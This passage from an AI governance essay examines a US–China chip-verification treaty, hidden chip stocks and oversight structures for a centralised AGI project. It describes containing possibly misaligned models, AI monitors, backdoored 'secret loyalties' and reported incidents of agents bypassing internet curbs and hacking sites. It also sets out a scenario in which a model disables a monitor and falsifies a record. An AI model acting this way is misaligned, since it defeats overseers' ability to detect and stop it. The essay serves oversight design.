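3. Move the chips to inspected data centres. The scenario calls these "whitesites". Each side's auditors make sure that monitoring devices there are in place and that nobody has tampered with them. Engineers would need one or two years to get the devices ready.
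4. Open up the research. Companies publish their methods, though not their weights, so dozens of them can catch up with the leaders. A company that can't keep a better algorithm to itself has less reason to look for one. The authors want progress to come mainly from extra chips, which inspectors can count.
5. Set a joint limit. From the early 2030s both countries raise the permitted level of capability at the same time and the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train and sell models below it. In the mid-2030s the limit stops at about the level of the best human experts, and AIs of that level spend years working on alignment.

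These AIs might not be fully aligned, so safety during the long stop depends on containing them. Connections to the data centres would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did. Foreign monitors are a good idea because they are less likely to share the same blind spots. But OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed in 2026 that their test environments were sealed, and far more capable models would be looking for gaps.

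Each country's newest computers are in places the other can reach if the deal collapses. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a country that broke the agreement would therefore lose the advantage it was after. This is close to deterrence by sabotage, except that both sides have arranged the targets in advance and can see what goes on inside them.

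The proposal is to keep the limit only temporarily, partly because agreements end. Russia and the United States let their last nuclear arms treaty expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms could also make a secret project too small to find, as they could under a halt. The remaining reason to hurry is that some chips may be hidden.

### The chips that nobody finds

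The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

One author gave some of the underlying figures in an online discussion. In the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the computing power of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of that goes to AI research and development. The secret project therefore has about 0.5% of the compute that the world had been using for that work. If 500,000 is 1.5% of China's total, China has about 33 million.

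The 98.5% looks optimistic given the scale of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure was about a third of all China's compute at the time. It is 2% of the 33 million, and the top of the range is almost 5%. If those chips still worked in 2029 and China managed to hide them all, they could exceed the remaining 1.5%.

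Sales records can also take a long time to trace. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed was still under investigation in November 2026. An agreement would speed up such investigations if China opened its companies' records, but those companies would have to admit to buying smuggled chips.

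If 5% stayed hidden, the secret project would have 3.3 times as many chips. The time this would save depends on what is holding the project back. The table assumes that a project with 1.5% needs exactly ten years:

| What holds the project back | 1.5% hidden | 5% hidden | 10% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, so twice as many halve the time | 10 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Chips and other things, so it takes four times as many to halve the time | 10 years | 5.5 years | 3.9 years |
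| Waiting for better algorithms, which halve the compute it needs every two years | 10 years | 6.5 years | 4.5 years |

In the last row, algorithms improve at a third of their recent speed because Plan A tries to slow them down. If it failed, the extra chips would matter less, but the original ten years would be much too long.

If 5% of the chips are hidden and the secret project starts in 2029, it succeeds before 2036 in every row of the table. Plan A holds back superintelligence until 2040, so the two governments would have to find more of the chips or finish their alignment work sooner.

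A secret project might do worse than this. One commenter estimates that most chips fail after about five years of use, so the project would need a secret supply of new ones. A larger project is also easier to spot. At the wattage of H100 servers, 5% of China's chips would draw about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors, although newer chips might need half of that. The paper also predicts that better monitoring and reliable lie detectors would expose any secret project before 2040. Lie detectors that work on trained officials would require a major advance, so a government shouldn't sign a treaty that depends on them.

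Published models can also provide clues about undeclared chips. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue showed that a model's weights can retain traces of the type of chip that generated their starting values. Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that he found signs of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. The method was right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It can't be used on a secret project that publishes no models, and a company might have rented the chips abroad.

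### Objections to Plan A

Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, and that people with more political skill might build something more persuasive on it. His reply doesn't explain why leaders would agree. Astral Codex Ten gives a better answer for China, arguing that it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. A commenter objected that a deal could be good for China but weaken Xi Jinping and the officials around him, who would make the decision. They might still prefer a deal to losing the race, but the plan covers Chinese politics in much less detail than American politics.

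The fourth step, open research, is the hardest to defend. If the agreement collapsed, dozens of laboratories, rather than two or three, might know how to build superintelligence, and nobody could withdraw the published research. New methods might also make already downloaded models more dangerous. Its proponents reply that openness lets everyone check for dangerous work and discourages companies from looking for better algorithms. But Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

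Another critic doubts that regulators could manage this, and imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that quietly makes its model smarter. In this example, the American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined over environmental concerns. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. This critic would rather dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, because governments are better at controlling physical objects. One of the scenario's authors agreed that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would then be far more valuable, because their owner would have no rivals with advanced AI.

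An official could drop open research and keep the rest of the plan. Companies would show their methods to inspectors from both countries without publishing them. This would make it harder for smaller countries and independent scientists to check for danger, but less would leak if the agreement failed.

Several readers complained that tracking every AI chip would require a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that people in Silicon Valley tend to see a dictatorship in what people in Washington consider ordinary regulation. That reply is fair while the rules cover only large data centres, but it will be less so if ordinary computers become powerful enough to train dangerous models. This is one reason the programme's advocates want to finish it before then.

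*What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the inspection system but argues that leaders could explain away the evidence it produced. Inspectors who found an unregistered rack of chips would probably be told it was a clerical error, which would sometimes be true. The treaty should therefore specify in advance what happens if, for example, 10,000 chips leave a factory and only 9,000 reach an inspected site.

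A joint project like Forethought's would probably fail less visibly. The United States might start classifying major decisions as ordinary ones, which it could decide alone, and its allies might respond by funding their own models. Under Plan A, early signs of failure would include leading researchers suddenly ceasing to publish and delays in admitting inspectors.

### What governments were offering in late 2026

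By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). American and Chinese officials met the weekend before to discuss a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to Galetti's *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (2026).

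On 16 November, the day President Trump left for Asia expecting to meet President Xi again, the United States issued its new rule on rented chips. Besides the licences, the rule makes overseas data centres identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. Plan A would require similar disclosures from both the United States and China. The United States is imposing them on one side to protect its lead, which may make China less willing to share the same information voluntarily later.

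China's public language was changing too. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

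The essay is encouraging for supporters of Plan A, because it presents AI as a danger to humanity, not just an American threat. But it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

Britain made the most specific diplomatic proposal. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

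The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the Compact could include the two countries that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't binding. None of the Compact's four subjects includes counting chips or limiting capability. The Compact could still help prepare for Plan A if "independent checks" came to mean letting foreign inspectors into data centres. If each country checks only its own companies, the Compact will do little to reassure a rival.

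### First steps that do not need a treaty

Governments can do some of the groundwork without choosing a design. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues looked for measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared dangers never appeared. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would be worth it, so their list should appeal to people who would never support Plan A. The full version, from the Institute for Progress, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying agreements.

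The most useful first steps are these:

1. Track new chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed it with overwhelming support and that the Senate's annual defence bill includes a version. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering messages with a secret key, though a thief who extracts the key can fake the location. Tracking would help against smuggling whether or not a treaty followed.
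2. Test the monitoring devices. The engineering firm behind Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is building a pilot that taps the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia chips, so that an inspector can repeat some of the work and see whether the results match. Another firm, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack such devices and publishes the results, including failures. Both firms hope to see a market for this technology, but published failures are good evidence from anyone. Allies could use the devices on each other's data centres first.
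3. Finish the channel for AI incidents. If an American agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a military attack. A call from Washington within the hour could prevent a serious mistake.
4. Promise allies some notice. The United States could commit itself to 30 days' warning before cutting off a friendly country's access to a model, except in an emergency that it had defined beforehand. This would cost very little and would give allies a reason to rely on American AI.
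5. Protect employees who report false declarations. Inspectors can count chips, but the staff know what the chips are for. A brief for the United Nations (2025) includes whistleblower protection among its methods of verification, and warns that companies' own reports can't replace outside checks.

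## Who commands a programme and who checks it

Allies and foreign inspectors can limit a programme only from the outside, so someone inside it still has to decide when to train a new model, when to stop and what to do with the result. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, if progress speeds up enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Whoever ran the project would then have more power than any elected leader has ever had.

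### One project or several

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence should be under the chain of command that already controls the American military. He says the military could seize power, but that the restraints on it have held without private companies needing their own nuclear arsenals as a counterweight.

In a footnote, he writes that the head of an AI company could stage a coup without employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. But a president with the same AI could do without officers who might refuse an illegal order. This weakens his argument and supports Katzke and Futerman's doubt that the old restraints would survive superintelligence.

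Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson disagree in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess is that merging Western projects into one would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they are very unsure. They accept that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but expect the gain to be modest. Regulation could also slow that race, and competition sometimes helps safety because rivals look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible.

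Critics of a single project mainly fear a coup. A project without competitors has no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so a small group could keep them for itself. Someone could also train a model to have a secret loyalty, so that it served one person while appearing to serve everyone. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect this. The White House could also work far more closely with one project than with five, because there is only one president.

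Rules could reduce these dangers. For example, the government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbid the project to lobby or invest in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson think such rules are a weaker check than competition. A company with rivals loses customers if it hoards its best model, but rules constrain a project only if somebody enforces them.

Supporters of a single project can reply that every developer of dangerous AI puts everyone's safety at risk. If three projects each ran an independent 5% risk of losing control, the chance of at least one failure would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³). This favours a merger only if the merged project takes fewer such risks than the three would separately. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to provoke China to speed up, in which case the merged project might take more.

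The choice also depends on how likely AI is to escape control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports the views of 12 current or former frontier researchers, who typically gave a 10% to 80% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Someone whose estimate is near 80% has good reason to worry more about a race than about a coup.

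Hadshar and Davidson mention a compromise in which the single project could only pretrain models and test their safety. It would have to share access with private companies, which would adapt and sell the models. The compromise was more attractive in 2024 than it is now. Developers have since made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so the companies would be doing some of the most dangerous work. Moving that work into the project would give it back much of the power the compromise was supposed to take away.

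### Company heads, a president or several bodies

Company heads are currently in command. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work, and Sam Altman said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic replied that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, but each was assessing its own models.

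The White House accord leaves that arrangement in place because it calls for companies to police themselves, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On 4 October the president also announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. According to Crowell & Moring, it is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February.

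A president could replace the companies' separate judgements with one decision, but everyone would then depend on that decision being right. In late September, just as OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. If he had had sole command of the laboratories, OpenAI's engineers might have had to continue training.

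Americans are already uneasy about giving one person this much authority over nuclear weapons. Gibbons notes in War on the Rocks that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use them first, and that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to their use.

The usual defence of giving a president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that there may be only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. In an AI programme, stopping can be that urgent but continuing rarely is, so it makes sense to let one person stop a training run and require several to restart it.

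*America's Superintelligence Project* also proposes that several people approve major decisions. The leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would each have to sign off on a dangerous training run. A full-time ombudsman with technical expertise would have some authority over development and report directly to the project's head. The Harris brothers point out that nuclear commanders are sometimes given authority to act quickly, with extra checks. An AI programme could similarly let its cyber defenders block an attack at once, while reserving larger decisions for people who answer to voters.

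| Who commands | What restrains them | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A company head | Investors, the company's board, and staff who may leave | Stopping costs money, and rivals may carry on |
| The president alone | Elections, impeachment, courts, and officials who may refuse | One bad judgement binds every laboratory |
| Several bodies | One another | They delay a necessary decision, or one body takes control of the rest |

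A company's board can be a weak restraint. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harris brothers that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. An earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman in 2023, but staff forced it to reverse the decision within days. Dividing command between several bodies is the best of the three arrangements, provided the law gives each body a power the others can't easily take away.

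### A working design

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes such an arrangement in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She held semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and looked for precedents in government and industry. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development.

Her method can produce sensible proposals but can't show that they would work together, because nobody has run a project like this. She also leaves the risks of concentrated power outside the scope of her paper, although they are Forethought's main objection. The design has seven parts:

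| Part | What it does | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Tell leaders quickly about dangerous abilities | CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence |
| Pause protocols | Let junior staff or the president stop a training run | The cord that Toyota's workers pull to stop production |
| Board | Approves or forbids major steps | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Check the safety work and estimate the danger | Special inspectors general, such as the one for Afghanistan |
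| Geopolitics division | Tracks rivals and plans for crises | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| Verification project | Develops ways to check compliance with treaties | A joint American and Soviet experiment in 1988 |
| Rules for automated research | Limit what AI researchers may do without people | Companies' plans to use AI for safety research |

CRITIC is a useful precedent because the officials who ran it measured how fast it worked. Tidwell, in *Notes on the Critic System*, explains that in 1957 a critical message took an average of nine and a half hours to get from a reporter in the field to an intelligence user in Washington. The new system started in July 1958 and soon cut this to about an hour and a half. By the end of its first year the average was an hour or less. (Hastings-Woodhouse describes these as times to reach the White House, which is slightly further than Tidwell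 measured.)

The CRITIC system sent every message marked CRITIC to all the main agencies at once. People still slowed it down. One reporter addressed a message personally to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so officials had to wake him in the middle of the night before anyone else could read it. Others wrote messages that were far too long. An AI programme should therefore use a short form with a fixed list of recipients.

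Tidwell also warns that a single message may look trivial until somebody in Washington combines it with others. The same is true of AI incidents, such as the message board that one OpenAI team noticed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so engineers need permission to report things that may turn out to be nothing.

Hastings-Woodhouse's Board would be a civilian body of technical experts. The president might appoint its members and the Senate confirm them, as with the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities. That board can have up to five members, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's advice, but Congress would give the AI Board authority to make binding decisions, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

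Engineers would have to make a safety case to the Board before and after pretraining, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it new permissions. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the Board. The Board would judge only whether the step was technically safe, and elected leaders would decide how to use the model. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that these questions overlap, since fear of China could affect how much risk the Board accepts.

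Two teams would help the Board. Auditors would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. Risk monitors would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster before the next step. They would have no say in whether to take that step, so they would be under less pressure to produce a convenient number. Their estimates would still be rough. A nuclear engineer has to show that a reactor design would suffer a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody knows how to make a comparable calculation for an advanced AI.

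The geopolitics division would also be separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. It would prepare detailed plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of a model, and an attempted coup from inside the project. The verification project could be based in a national laboratory, outside the secret core, where it could work more easily with other countries.

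Automated research needs its own limit because people can check work only so fast. If AI made research 30 times faster, checking it might take 30 times as many hours, so a team of 20 reviewers would have to grow to 600 to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up and a list of decisions that no AI may make.

She concedes that researchers can't yet write a full safety case for models much stronger than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore have to pause, possibly for a long time. People who want a halt may find that reassuring, but a president who set up the project to beat China would be tempted to change the rules.

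### An emergency, hour by hour

Suppose a programme receives an intelligence report one evening that a Chinese laboratory is only eight weeks behind. The next night, an engineer on shift sees a partly trained model switch off a monitor during a test and falsify the record. This resembles the dilemma that Aschenbrenner thought no regulator could handle. Hastings-Woodhouse's design specifies a report within the hour and a further escalation within several more hours. Under that design, the night might go as follows, with the other times added for illustration.

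| Time | What happens | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The engineer asks the duty officer to stop the run | The engineer, however junior |
| 2:10 | The run stops, and an urgent message goes to the president's office, the Board, the auditors and the risk monitors | The duty officer carries out the stop |
| 3:00 | The engineer's written reasons reach the auditors and risk monitors | They judge whether the threat is credible |
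| 8:00 | They take a credible threat to the Board and a senior official | The Board can extend the pause |
| Days later | The technical team presents a safety case | The Board can allow training to resume |

Senior staff take turns as duty officer and have no contact with the model during their turn, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The president can also order a stop, but only through the duty officer, because a data centre without outside connections can't have a remote switch.

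A clear rule about who stops a run would have helped OpenAI in September 2026. When the automatic stop failed, there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Letting every engineer stop the training run carries some risk of sabotage. A spy could stop it repeatedly, so longer pauses need approval from more senior people. Honest mistakes would cause little delay. If staff wrongly stopped training once a month and lost eight hours each time, the programme would lose four days a year, about 7% of its eight-week lead.

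The design is less clear about how to restart training after a false alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse wants staff to resolve problems at a low level where they can, but also to have a safety case before training resumes. A practical rule would let the auditors restart a run if they could trace the alarm to, say, a broken sensor. If the model had done something unexpected, the decision would go to the Board.

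In this case, the Board has to decide whether anyone understands why the model falsified the record. The Chinese laboratory's progress shouldn't affect that judgement, because it doesn't make the American model any safer, but it does affect what the president does next. The geopolitics division should first check the report, because wartime leaders were badly wrong about Germany's bomb effort. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the full-scale American project was only six months old when Germany decided against an all-out effort because its experts thought a bomb would take three to four years.

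If the analysts reply that the rival is between one and six months behind, a ten-day investigation would not use up the lead, even at the low end of that range. If the problem proves serious and lasting, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes telling China about the pause, showing it evidence of the danger if possible, and opening talks on a treaty.

The president might still want to resume the run, but the design gives the president no power to order this. If the Board had five members and required a two-thirds majority to resume, any two could keep the run stopped. But a president who can't overrule the Board may try to replace its members. In June 2025, three months before Hastings-Woodhouse's paper came out, President Trump dismissed one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members. Congress can pass a law protecting Board members from dismissal, but courts may not uphold it.

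Congress could instead allow an override on strict terms. The president would have to sign it personally, send the Board's objections to congressional leaders the same day, and wait 72 hours before training resumed. With an eight-week lead, a three-day delay is worth accepting to give others a chance to object. A president might still misuse the override, but there would be a record of the Board's objections.

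### Congress, courts and dissent

Only a statute can give the Board binding authority, so Congress has to pass one before any emergency. Congress was in a poor position to check the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner notes in Situational Awareness that even the vice president did not know about the bomb, and says the government probably shouldn't repeat that secrecy.

A White House today can also start a programme before consulting Congress. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* criticises the Genesis Mission for bypassing Congress while borrowing the language of a wartime weapons project. Congress still controlled much of the money, and both chambers refused the large increase that the Energy Department wanted. Control over funding would also help Congress check an AGI project, but only if legislators knew what they were funding.

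The Pentagon already has to send its inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, leaving out anything that would endanger national security. That is not often enough for AI. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the end of September the company had paused training twice. The auditors should report to a few legislators with full clearance every month, and immediately after any emergency stop.

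Courts are slower still. A judge could rule on whether the president had lawfully dismissed a Board member, but the training run might be over by then. Courts can do more to protect individuals. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lets workers refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this would protect an engineer who refused to work on a dangerous test, but wouldn't let them stop the whole project.

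Secrecy makes a programme harder to check. Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. The official committee that advised on using the bomb consulted a panel of four physicists, who were not full members. Many of their colleagues disagreed with them, and Leo Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it never reached President Truman.

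Secrecy can also help managers filter bad news. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that some AI companies use their policy teams as a "smokescreen" between researchers and the government. The Harris brothers heard this complaint from dozens of people on both sides, and they want overseers to talk to the researchers directly and constantly. This is probably the easiest improvement anyone has suggested, since it requires only clearances and a rule that managers may not sit in on the conversations.

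Hastings-Woodhouse adds a formal process for dissent, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. Three qualified people from outside the dissenter's chain of command would review the objection and would have to reach a decision. The dissenter could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal the decision.

An engineer who uses this channel may not have legal protection. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove when experts disagree that the danger exists. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress should adopt something like it before the project starts hiring, because engineers who have seen a colleague punished for speaking up will probably stay silent rather than rely on the courts to protect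 them.

### Signs that oversight has failed

Unannounced drills are the easiest way to test whether staff can stop a training run without permission. An inspector could ask a junior engineer to stop a harmless run at three in the morning, then record how long it takes and who is told. If the engineer phones a manager for permission first, the engineer does not have that authority in practice.

A year without any emergency stops should also worry the Board, because it might mean either that the models behaved well or that staff were afraid to speak. Auditors can find out by checking how people who stopped a run or filed an objection were treated afterwards, including whether they got worse assignments. They should also ask people who have resigned, since they have less to lose.

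The Board may stop doing its job without anyone abolishing it. The president might leave seats empty, or managers might schedule votes so late that a refusal would waste months of work. It is also a bad sign if intelligence analysts report that the rival is closer each time managers seek permission for something. Analysts can guard against this by recording their estimates in advance and comparing them later with what the rival released.

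The early signs of a coup would probably appear in access records. Inspectors should look for a model that only a few people can use, an official who questions a powerful model alone, or a version whose training data nobody outside the leader's office has seen. Ordinary tests may not reveal a model's secret loyalty, so separate teams should examine both the model and its training records. They should practise on models with deliberately hidden loyalties to see how often they find them.

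If the project's leaders refuse such an inspection, the law could require the inspectors to notify the Board and congressional leaders within a day, and could withhold funding for the next training run until the inspection takes place. Congress would have to pass this law early, while the project still needed federal money and its leaders had no AI that could help them do without that money.
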